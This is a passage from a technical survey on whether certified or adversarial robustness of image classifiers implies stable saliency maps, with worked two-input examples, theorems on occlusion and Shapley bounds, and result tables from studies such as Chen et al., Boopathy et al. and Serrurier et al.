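|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | gradient | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.50 points |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33 points |
| ViT-B16 | gradient | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.76 points |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41 points |

Pesce and colleagues describe the attack as significantly better than noise, but on ResNet-18 the advantage is small, and with fewer pixels, noise changes the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack does. On the transformer, the attack changes the maps nearly twice as much as noise does. The transformer's predictions were generally steadier than ResNet-18's under attack, but its maps changed more at this setting.

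Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as object names. CLIP's heatmap shows how closely each image patch matches a text. Their attack, X-Shift, uses gradients to move the heatmap towards something irrelevant, for example from a bench to the ground, while CLIP still labels the image "bench". Across three versions of CLIP and three datasets, no class probability changed by more than 0.004 in the reported results.

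The heatmaps changed less than Babadi and Karimipour suggest when they conclude that attackers can manipulate them arbitrarily. They measure overlap by comparing the top patches before and after the attack, dividing the number that appear in both maps by the number that appear in either. On ImageNet this overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55, so roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches remained top patches after the attack. On Flickr30k, a collection of everyday photographs, about 84% to 93% did. Attacks built for one version of CLIP also had some effect on other versions, but it was usually weaker.

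The curvature of a score is only part of the explanation here, because CLIP's heatmap is not a gradient map. The label depends on one vector that summarises the whole image, while the heatmap uses a separate vector for each patch. An attacker can therefore change many of the patch vectors while leaving the summary vector and the label almost unchanged.

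## When one kind of stability implies the other, worked on a small network

Functions of two inputs are enough to test whether a robustness certificate also guarantees a stable saliency map, because their slopes and safe radii are easy to calculate by hand.

### A certified label does not fix the gradient map

The network that illustrated α,β-CROWN has a certificate for the whole square in which x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Its margin is

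m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The margin never falls below 0.5 in the square, but its gradient takes four different values.

| Part of the square | Example point | Margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (0.01, 0) | 2.5 − 2x₁ | (−2, 0) |
| Top | (0, 0.01) | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | (−1, −1) |
| Bottom | (0, −0.01) | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) |
| Left | (−0.01, 0) | 2.5 | (0, 0) |

All four points lie within 0.01 of the centre, and the margin is at least 2.48 at each of them. Yet according to the gradient map, only x₁ matters at (0.01, 0), both inputs matter equally at (0, 0.01), and neither matters at (−0.01, 0).

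In this network x₂ never outranks x₁. A small ripple can make the two swap places:

m = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x₁) + 0.5x₂

The gradient is (10·cos(1000x₁), 0.5). At the origin it is (10, 0.5), so x₁ is the top input by a factor of 20. At x₁ = 0.00157 the cosine is zero and the gradient is (0, 0.5), so x₂ is the top input. The ripple never moves the margin by more than 0.01, so the label stays the same as long as x₂ is above −1.98. The label is therefore stable within a distance of 1.98 from the origin, which is more than 1,200 times the distance at which the top input changes.

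A small Lipschitz constant doesn't prevent this. The length of the gradient never exceeds 10.02, so dividing m by 10.02 makes it 1-Lipschitz. The two gradients become (0.998, 0.050) and (0, 0.050), and the top input still changes at a distance of 0.00157. The margin at the origin is now about 0.1, which certifies a radius of about 0.1, more than 60 times that distance.

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, removes the ripple. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01, the average slope for x₁ is 10·cos(1000x₁)·e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero, so the map is (0, 0.5) everywhere. For the ReLU network, the average at the centre of the square is (−1, 0), the mean of the four gradients in the table. With σ = 0.1, moving the input from the centre to (0.01, 0) changes the average only to (−1.06, 0).

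Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that this works for any function whose gradient has length at most G, and state that the SmoothGrad map changes by at most G/(2σ) times the distance the input moves. That constant is too small. The function |x| has slopes of −1 and 1, so G = 1, but near x = 0 its averaged slope changes by about 0.8/σ times the distance. A constant of 0.8·G/σ is correct, and for the ReLU network it limits the change in the map to 0.16 when the input moves by 0.01.

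They also prove that, with unlimited noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives the same map as a simplified version of LIME, which fits an unweighted linear model to the network's outputs on the copies. With a limited number, the map also contains random error. For SmoothGrad, the number of copies their proof requires grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while for the LIME variant it grows slightly faster than the number of inputs. In their experiments on data from online shopping and finance, both methods needed far fewer copies than the proofs require.

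### A stable map does not by itself protect the label

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient map is perfectly stable. But if its margin is 0.01 + x₁, the label at the origin changes as soon as x₁ falls by 0.01. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) point out in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that a stable gradient can be large or small, and that a large one makes adversarial examples easier to find.

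A stable gradient protects the label when the gradient's size and the margin are known. Let m be the margin at an image, let g be the length of the margin's gradient there, and suppose the gradient changes by at most η within a radius R.

1. Within R, the gradient's length is at most g + η.
2. Moving the image by a distance r ≤ R therefore lowers the margin by at most (g + η)·r.
3. The label cannot change within a radius of min(R, m/(g + η)).

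With m = 1, g = 2 and η = 0.5, the safe radius is 0.4 if R is at least 0.4. If R is only 0.3, the safe radius is 0.3. For an ℓ∞ ball, the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives replaces the gradient's length. With several rival classes, each class gives a radius, and the smallest one applies.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved the general form of this result in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They divide the margin by the largest norm of its gradient in the ball, and choose the R that gives the best guarantee. For a linear classifier, the guarantee is the exact distance to the nearest change of label. Their proof assumes that the scores are continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends it to all Lipschitz functions.

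Hein and Andriushchenko use the steepest slope near the image because a good robust classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between classes. A global Lipschitz constant would reflect only the sharp changes. In their experiments, the local slope bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which makes the certified radius up to eight times larger.

Most measures of explanation stability discard g. Two functions with margins 1 + 0.01x₁ and 1 + 100x₁ have the same normalized gradient map, which puts all the importance on x₁. At the origin, the label stays the same for perturbations smaller than 100 for the first function and 0.01 for the second. Ranking the inputs by importance also discards g.

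In some maps, the pixel scores together reflect the size of the class's score. With integrated gradients, they add up to the class's score on the image minus its score on the baseline. In a class activation map (CAM), which weights the features of the last convolutional layer, they add up to the class's score. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that any attack that changes the label must change such maps by at least a certain amount.

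Suppose an image scores 5.1 for "panda" and 4.4 for "gibbon". To change the label to "gibbon", an attacker has to close the 0.7 margin between the two scores. Each map adds up to its class's score, apart from a constant, so the absolute changes in the two maps must total at least 0.7, an average of at least 0.35 per map. An attack that keeps this average below half the margin therefore cannot change the label.

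The result depends on measuring both maps, because an attacker who raises "gibbon" to 5.2 can leave the "panda" map exactly as it was. Boopathy and colleagues tested this by searching for images that changed the label while changing the maps as little as possible. The attack could keep the measured change small more easily when they measured only the original class's map. The change stayed large, even as they increased ε, when they measured absolute changes in both maps.

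Normalizing the maps removes this protection too. If an attack multiplies every score in the "panda" map by 0.93 and every score in the "gibbon" map by 1.08, the class scores become 4.74 and 4.75 and the label changes. But every pixel keeps its rank and its share of the total in both maps.

### Balls in which no ReLU switches

In the ball of radius ε = 0.2 around (0.5, 0), x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. The inputs of the two ReLUs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so both ReLUs are active. Throughout the ball, the margin is therefore 2.5 − 2x₁ and its gradient is (−2, 0).

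Likewise, in any ReLU network, the gradient map cannot change within the ball if no ReLU is unstable there. A verifier that bounds the input of every ReLU can therefore sometimes certify the gradient map without extra computation.

However, this guarantee usually covers a much smaller ball than the label certificate. Around (0.5, 0), the label stays the same for any ε below 0.75, but the ReLUs are stable only for ε below 0.25. A ball of radius 0.3 includes (0.2, 0.3), where the gradient is (−1, −1).

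Lee and colleagues give a formula for the largest ℓ2 ball in which no ReLU switches. Until one switches, each ReLU's input z is a linear function of the pixels, so it reaches zero at a distance of |z| divided by the length of its gradient. The ball's radius is the smallest of these distances. At (0.5, 0), both ReLUs have z = 0.5 and a gradient of length √2, so the radius is 0.354. For an ℓ∞ ball, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, here 2, so the radius is 0.25.

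ReLUs can switch without changing the gradient. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every z, so its slope is always 1 even though both ReLUs switch at zero. The gradient may therefore be constant on a larger ball than the formula gives.

To enlarge these balls, Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, averaged over the hidden units:

‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)

The penalty makes each unit less steep and keeps its input away from zero. Computing it requires the slope of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel. To get these slopes, Lee and colleagues fix each ReLU in its current state, which makes the network linear. They then run the network on a blank image and, for each pixel, on an image in which only that pixel is 1. For MNIST digits this takes 785 images, which a graphics processor can handle together. Training steps were about 12 times faster than when the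 slopes were computed by backpropagation.

The table shows their results for fully connected networks on 10,000 MNIST test images. The radii are for ℓ2 balls in which no ReLU switches on or off.

| Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius | Linear regions containing test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
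| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The penalty increases the median radius 15-fold without a loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold if accuracy is allowed to fall by a percentage point. But these balls are still very small. The ℓ∞ radius can never exceed the ℓ2 radius, so ε = 0.1, a common choice for MNIST, is more than three times too large for the median image even in the last network. By contrast, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) certified the labels of more than 98% of MNIST test images at this ε with networks trained for certification.

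In the network with C = 1, some similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7, lie in the same linear region. The gradient map for each class is then the same for both digits, so having the same map doesn't imply having the same label, even for real test images.

Certified training might make the condition easier to meet. Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces the share of unstable ReLUs and certified training reduces it more. At ε = 0.1, the share after training on interval bounds was about a third of that after a strong form of adversarial training. But a network has thousands of ReLUs, and a single one switching can change the gradient.

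If k ReLUs are unstable, the gradient can take at most 2ᵏ values, which is still only a few when k is small. For example, at the point (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.16, x₁ + x₂ stays positive but x₁ − x₂ can change sign, so the gradient is either (−2, 0) or (−1, −1). The difference between these has length √2, so η can be √2 in the formula for a safe label.

Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. Each image has about 270,000 inputs, so computing the exact radii would have taken too much computation. They instead used a genetic algorithm to search for the largest change in the gradient at ε = 8/256 for each of 1,024 test images. The penalty lowered the median of these changes by only 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, and the largest by 29%.

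Of the 1,024 images found by this search, only 42 changed label in the ordinary network and 40 in the penalized one. So the gradient usually changed a lot without the label changing, even on networks with no certificate. An attack aimed at the label would probably have changed many more labels.

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) study the average density of boundaries between linear regions around data points when each hidden unit's threshold is shifted by a little random noise. A hidden unit adds more to this density when its input is near zero and has a steep slope. The size and slope of that input also determine Lee and colleagues' radius.

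Patel and Montúfar prove that this density gives an upper bound on the function's total variation, which measures how steep it is on average over the data. This may help explain an earlier observation by Humayun and colleagues that the number of regions near the data sometimes drops sharply late in training while robustness to attack improves. But the bound needs further conditions, because a steep linear function has no boundaries near the data. It also concerns average steepness, whereas an attacker looks for the worst direction at one image.

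### For occlusion maps the link holds

With x₋ᵢ for the image after masking input i (here by setting it to zero), the occlusion score for the margin is

sᵢ(x) = m(x) − m(x₋ᵢ)

Suppose the margin moves by at most c within the ball around x and within the ball around each masked image. Masking cannot increase the distance between two images, so each term of the score moves by at most c and the score moves by at most 2c, as with global robustness.

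The order of two scores is also safe if they differ by more than 2c. When one score is subtracted from the other, m(x) cancels:

s₁(x) − s₂(x) = m(x₋₂) − m(x₋₁)

At (0.5, 0.2) the network's margin is 1.5. Masking x₁ raises it to 2.3 and masking x₂ leaves it at 1.5, so the scores are −0.8 and 0. The absolute slopes sum to at most 2, so with ε = 0.16 the margin moves by at most c = 0.32. The scores differ by 0.8, which is more than 2c = 0.64, so their order cannot change. At the neighbouring point (0.34, 0.36) the scores are −0.34 and −0.02, but the gradient map has jumped from (−2, 0) to (−1, −1).

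Normalizing can break this guarantee as well. At (0.01, 0), the occlusion scores are −0.02 and 0, and at (0, 0.01) they are 0 and −0.01. No score changes by more than 0.02, but once the scores are divided by their total, all the importance shifts from x₁ to x₂.

A label certificate doesn't give a value for c, but the confidence-bounded robustness that Katz and colleagues tested gives c = 2γ. That robustness must hold around each masked image as well as the original, so a photograph with 196 patches to mask requires bounding the margin around 197 images.

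This requirement helps explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw an occlusion map change greatly under noise that barely affected the predicted probability. If m(x) hardly moves, any large change in a score must come from the network's output on the masked images. That output may be much more sensitive to small input changes, because masked images look unlike the network's training data.

### Theorems for removal-based maps

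A global Lipschitz constant covers the masked images automatically. Lin and colleagues use it to prove a bound for a whole family of removal methods. Let φ(x) be the list of scores for d inputs, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the output that the scores explain. For occlusion and Shapley values, with a fixed replacement value,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The factor 2L comes from the argument for occlusion. A Shapley value averages many differences between two outputs, so it can't change by more than the largest change in any of those differences. The factor √d arises because all d scores may change by this amount at once. RISE averages the output over random masks that keep a given pixel. It uses no differences, so its factor is √d instead of 2√d.

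If the output is a probability, every occlusion or Shapley score lies between −1 and 1, so the map cannot change by more than 2√d, however far the image moves. The bound is therefore useful only when L times the distance the image moves is well below 1. With L = 100, that distance must be well below 0.01.

The same bound holds if the method replaces removed pixels with random values from the data. If it instead draws values that fit the remaining pixels, L in the bound becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output (1 for a probability) and M measures how quickly the distribution of the removed pixels changes with the remaining ones. For two inputs with a joint Gaussian distribution and a correlation of 0.9, the formula in the paper gives M = 1.54, so the extra term is about 3.1 when B = 1. As the correlation approaches 1, M grows without limit. Neighbouring pixels are often strongly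 correlated, so this term could be large for images.

Drawing replacement values that fit the other pixels helps keep explanations stable when the network itself changes. Lin and colleagues compared two logistic models with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on data whose first two inputs are always equal, so the models always agree on that data. Their Shapley values were nearly identical when the replacement values fitted the other inputs. They could differ widely with a fixed replacement value, because it can make the first two inputs unequal, and the models disagree on such inputs.

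To test the bound for changed inputs, Lin and colleagues used a logistic model with four inputs, for which they could calculate L. No observed change exceeded the bound, and the largest changes grew in proportion to L. They then trained image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. More weight decay made the maps change less.

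That could have a trivial cause, since a flatter network has smaller scores and so smaller changes in them. But Lin and colleagues found the same trend with rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores. However, they perturbed their test images in random directions, so the experiments show how much a typical perturbation changes the map, not how much an attacker could change it.

Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative in many cases, because L reflects the steepest part of the network, wherever that is. A general bound of this kind still cannot be improved without further assumptions. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) multiplies the network's Lipschitz constant by that of the explanation as a function of the network's output, and gives a one-input example that reaches the product exactly. A gradient map isn't a function of the output alone, so the sine ripple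 does not contradict this result.

A Lipschitz bound can also fail to establish stability. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves that the scores of EVA, a method that uses a verifier, change by at most 4L(r + r′), where r is the radius that the verifier examines and r′ is how far the image moves. When r′ is zero, the scores cannot change, but the bound is still 4Lr. It limits the total change but doesn't show that smaller changes to the image have smaller effects.

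A global constant may be too strict for a network that is smooth around most images. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) instead consider the share of random input pairs, drawn from the data and within a distance r of each other, whose outputs differ by at most L times their distance. For Shapley values and for methods that remove one feature at a time, they use this share to prove a lower bound on the share of pairs whose maps differ by at most 2√d·L times their distance. For RISE, they prove a result only when every pair meets the condition on outputs.

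The theorem for removing one input needs an assumption about masked inputs that Khan and colleagues don't state. Suppose x₁ is always above 0.5 in the data, and the network is constant in that region but oscillates with x₂ when x₁ = 0. Every pair in the data then meets the condition with L = 0, so by the theorem the occlusion map should never change. But masking x₁ sets it to zero, so the score for x₁ oscillates with x₂. For Shapley values, Khan and colleagues do assume that the data distribution includes masked inputs, ideally as a very small share. If masked inputs are that rare, however, a network can oscillate on all of them and still meet the condition for nearly every pair.

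In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the predicted minimum held for all 84 combinations of seven datasets, four classifiers and three explanation methods, often by a wide margin. Networks trained with a tighter limit on the Lipschitz constant also had explanations that changed less. But they set r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as close. The results therefore describe how explanations vary between different images more than how they respond to changes too small to see.

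Even a smooth network can have unstable explanations if the explanation method itself is discontinuous. Khan and colleagues give the example of LIME for tabular data, which can sort each input's values into bins before fitting a linear model. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then get completely different explanations.

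## Whether robustly trained networks have steadier saliency maps

Hand-built functions show that a certified label need not come with a stable map, but the two may occur together more often in networks trained on real images. To test this, some researchers train networks to resist attacks and then examine their maps. Others train networks to produce better maps and then test whether attacks can change the labels.

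### Alignment between an image and its gradient

Gradient maps of ordinary networks usually look like noise, while those of robust networks often show parts of the object. To explain this, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured alignment, the degree to which a gradient map resembles its image. For an image x and the gradient g of the winning class's score,

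alignment = |x·g| / ‖g‖

In a linear classifier with two classes and score w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, so the alignment is |w·x|/‖w‖. This is also the distance from x to the boundary, because the boundary lies where w·x = 0 and the shortest path to it runs along w. For x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), both quantities are 3. They reach their maximum of 5 when w points in the same direction as x. In this model, a more robust classifier always has a saliency map that looks more like the image.

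Adding a constant to the score makes the distance and the alignment unequal. With w = (1, 0) and score w·x − 2, the distance falls to 1 while the alignment stays at 3. Etmann and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's score is likewise the sum of g·x and a term that comes from the constants in its layers, so the two quantities can differ there too.

The experiments used networks trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, at 16 penalty strengths on MNIST and seven on ImageNet, with 1,000 images attacked per network. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with distance at first, then levelled off at about the point where the constants began to make up more than half of the margin.

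The relation was weaker for individual images. Within a single MNIST network, images farther from the decision boundary had clearly higher alignment, but within an ImageNet network the two showed no visible correlation. On ImageNet, then, a saliency map that resembles its photograph does not indicate that the network classifies that photograph robustly.

A saliency map can resemble its image and still be unstable. Alignment is how closely a map matches its own image, and stability depends on how much the map changes between neighbouring images. A linear classifier's map is the same for every image, so it is stable even if it looks nothing like the image. Only very high alignment would guarantee stability. If the cosine between map and image is 0.99 for two nearly identical images, each map lies within about 8° of its image, so the maps are at most about 16° apart. With a cosine of 0.1, they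 could be 168° apart. Nielsen and colleagues also warn that judging maps by eye may favour those that match how people recognise an object over those that reflect how the network does.

### Adversarial training and penalties on map changes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, measured the robustness of both labels and saliency maps on the same networks. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on changes in integrated gradients, and that penalty combined with adversarial training. They attacked the labels, then separately ran Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on the maps of correctly classified images. Each cell gives accuracy under the label attack, followed by the share of the top 100 pixels (1,000 for flowers) that remained in the top group under the map attack.

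| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Map penalty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00% / 46.61% | 92.47% / 62.56% | 81.43% / 71.36% | 88.17% / 72.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01% / 39.01% | 73.01% / 46.12% | 65.95% / 59.22% | 70.26% / 72.08% |
| Traffic signs | 21.05% / 54.16% | 83.24% / 68.85% | 75.24% / 74.81% | 77.12% / 74.04% |
| Flowers | 0.00% / 8.12% | 41.91% / 55.87% | 24.26% / 64.68% | 47.06% / 66.33% |

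Adversarial training made saliency maps more stable on every dataset, although its loss has no term for them. Stability rose by between 7 points on Fashion-MNIST and 48 on flowers. But adversarial training gave the most robust labels and the least stable maps of the three robust methods on the first three datasets. On flowers, the combined method did best on both measures, but the accuracies are all multiples of 1/136, which suggests a test set of 136 images. The combined method's 5-point lead over adversarial training would then be seven images.

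The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. The map penalty alone scored slightly lower than adversarial training on Kendall's rank correlation, both on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and on flowers (0.759 against 0.778).

The map penalty protects labels because it directly limits how much the loss can rise. It uses integrated gradients of the loss between an image x and an altered copy x′, so the pixels' contributions add up to loss(x′) − loss(x). Adding the largest such sum in the ball to loss(x) would give the highest loss in the ball, which adversarial training tries to reduce. Chen and colleagues instead add up the absolute values of the contributions, so +5 and −5 count as 10 and do not cancel. This total is never smaller than the change in the loss, so a low penalty keeps the loss from rising much. The gain in label robustness therefore doesn't show that stable maps cause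 robust labels. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) connects a later map penalty to adversarial training in a similar way.

Boopathy and colleagues penalised changes in class activation maps. One version of the penalty covers only the correct class's map, and another also covers the maps of rival classes. They tested each network on 200 images, with a 200-step attack on the labels and a separate attack on the maps. The table shows results for a small MNIST network trained with ε = 0.3. Map stability is Kendall's correlation between the original and attacked maps.

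| Training | Accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.3 | Map stability, ε = 0.3 | Under attack, ε = 0.4 | Map stability, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | −0.085 | 0% | −0.085 |
| Adversarial | 98.0% | 89.0% | 0.857 | 0% | 0.136 |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.278 | 0% | 0.094 |
| Activation-map penalty, correct class | 97.5% | 12.5% | 0.692 | 8.0% | 0.278 |
| Activation-map penalty, all classes | 95.0% | 79.0% | 0.913 | 14.0% | 0.320 |

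At the training radius, adversarial training again gave the most robust labels, while the penalty on all classes gave the most stable maps. The network penalized only on the correct class had fairly stable maps, but attacks changed most of its labels. This fits Boopathy and colleagues' theorem, which requires measuring the rival class's map as well as the correct class's.

The integrated-gradients penalty did far worse here than in Chen and colleagues' own test, where the network kept 81.43% accuracy under attack on MNIST. Different networks or attack strengths may explain the gap, but the protection was not dependable.

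On a subset of ImageNet, all the robust networks were trained with ε = 0.003, which is less than one step in pixel brightness. At ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept only 7% accuracy under attack, compared with 4% for the ordinary network, but its map stability was 0.884, compared with 0.673. Adversarial training can therefore make saliency maps more stable even at a radius where it hardly protects the predicted labels.

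Boopathy and colleagues also report that their penalty gave 27% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with 17% for adversarial training. That baseline is weak, since De Palma's much smaller adversarially trained network reached 41.62% at the same radius.

### Training gradients to match sensible maps

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested whether giving a network interpretable gradients is enough to make it robust. They trained networks to match their gradients to a target map for each image, while also penalising the size of the gradient. The targets came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, and were either plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad. As controls, they used a penalty on gradient size alone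 and targets with randomly scrambled pixels. These are their results for a large CIFAR-10 network.

| Training | Accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack, ε = 80/255 | Under ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 90.34% | 75.14% | 25.37% |
| Gradient-size penalty only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 2.51% |
| Scrambled targets | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.87% |
| SmoothGrad targets, ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 1.84% |
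| Gradient targets, robust network | 85.39% | 62.45% | 8.20% |
| SmoothGrad targets, robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 14.25% |

Under the ℓ2 attack, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from smaller gradients, since even scrambled targets gave 58.20%. The content of the targets mattered more under the ℓ∞ attack. In a further test on MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each target. The more they scrambled, the less robust the network became, even though its gradients also shrank, so gradient size alone cannot explain the loss of robustness.

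Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients themselves contribute to robustness. But the useful targets all came from an adversarially trained network, so the new network may have copied its teacher's robustness. SmoothGrad targets from an ordinary network did no better on CIFAR-10 than scrambled ones. They reply that SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients, and that one MNIST network was more robust than its teacher, with 41.22% against 32.07% at ε = 0.25. But SmoothGrad averages over noise, which may simply give a cleaner copy of the teacher's gradients. Targets drawn by people would be a better test. The experiment also measured only the robustness of labels, so it doesn't show whether the new maps were stable.

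### Maps of 1-Lipschitz networks

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius for every image, so it is a more direct test than a network that has only withstood attacks. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) compared such networks with unconstrained ones of similar size in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the gradient maps of nearby images, computed as 1 minus the paper's instability score.

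| Dataset | 1-Lipschitz | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| CelebA (faces, "mustache" label) | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks had steadier maps on all four datasets, and the same held for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Still, a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 allows the maps to change a lot. The 1-Lipschitz networks were also less accurate, at 67% versus 75% on ImageNet and 96% versus 98% on cats and dogs. The two groups of networks also differed in their activation functions and training losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint.

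The training loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for two separable classes, the gradient of the ideal solution points along the line to the nearest boundary point, and the absolute value of the score equals the distance to it. The gradient map therefore shows the direction of the smallest change that would alter the label.

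Even this ideal map can be unstable. Suppose a class occupies the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the score is the distance to the nearest edge, 1 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|). At (0.01, 0) the nearest edge is on the right, so the gradient is (−1, 0). At (0, 0.01) the nearest edge is at the top, so the gradient is (0, −1). Both points have a certified radius of 0.99, almost the largest possible, yet all the importance moves from one input to the other. Near the middle of an edge, where the certified radius is small, the gradient is constant. Within a single network, the images with the largest certificates could therefore have the least stable maps, even if 1-Lipschitz networks have steadier maps on average.

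Testing this requires measuring both certified radius and map stability for each image. A limited arXiv search for work from 2025 onwards found no study that reports both on the same images. The search did not specifically cover medical studies or the maps of networks trained on interval bounds, so such measurements may exist. Networks have a lower share of unstable ReLUs after interval training, which is some reason to expect steadier gradient maps.

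### Curvature, gradient size and accuracy

Robust training changes several properties of a network at once, and any of them might make its saliency maps steadier. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared adversarial training with other ways of reducing curvature. They trained ResNet-50 on Imagenette and attacked the direction of its gradient map. Their sensitivity score is close to 0 if the direction barely changes and can reach 2 if it reverses.

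| Training | Accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

A higher learning rate, with no robustness term, steadied the maps more than adversarial training did. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. For a loss of a·w²/2, a step with learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηa, so w grows without limit if the curvature a exceeds 2/η. Training with large steps therefore cannot settle where the loss curves sharply in the weights. Less curvature in the weights tends to mean less curvature in the pixels as well, because the first layer multiplies the weights by the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version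 of this link under fairly strong assumptions about training.

Lower curvature is therefore a plausible common cause of steadier saliency maps and more robust labels. It keeps the gradient's direction from changing quickly and the slope from growing as an attacker perturbs the image. The comparison covers map stability, accuracy and compute, but not label robustness, so it cannot show whether the higher learning rate also protected labels.

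Smaller gradients are a less convincing explanation. They can enlarge the safe radius for the label if the margin stays the same, but they make the map's direction easier to change. A change of length 0.5 at right angles to the gradient turns a gradient of length 10 by about 3° and one of length 0.5 by 45°. Shrinking every pixel's score by the same factor would not improve a rank correlation or make the map's direction steadier.

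Loss of accuracy can make saliency maps look stable. The network given softplus only after training had the steadiest map, but it was no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. Steadier maps do not require a loss of accuracy, though, because the network with the gradient penalty and the one with the higher learning rate both had steadier maps and higher accuracy than the ordinary network.

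The benefit also depends on the kind of map. Attention maps show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of an image, and those weights add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that an attacker can change such a map more when the attention layer can concentrate its weight on fewer parts. A higher learning rate allows more concentration, so the training that steadied a transformer's gradient maps could make its attention maps less stable.

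## Explanations computed by a robustness verifier, from VeriX onward

VeriX, a program by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, explains a prediction by finding a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantee the label while the others vary by up to ε. A verifier proves the guarantee, so the explanation is also a robustness certificate, but only for changes to the other pixels. This definition of an explanation closely follows one that La Malfa and colleagues developed for language models in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021).

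### Freeing one pixel at a time

Let A be the pixels that stay fixed, and call the others free. A is a verified explanation of an image x at radius ε if, for every image x′,

x′ = x on A and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ x′ has the same label as x

Because the whole image always qualifies, VeriX looks for a minimal explanation, which loses the guarantee if it loses any of its pixels.

VeriX starts with no free pixels and goes through the pixels in a chosen order. At each pixel, a verifier (Marabou in the experiments) checks whether the label can change when that pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary by up to ε. The pixel becomes free if the verifier proves that the label cannot change, and stays in the explanation if the verifier finds a counterexample.

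Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an input of nine features, tested in order.

| Feature tested | Features allowed to vary | Result | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | proof | none |
| 2 | 1, 2 | proof | none |
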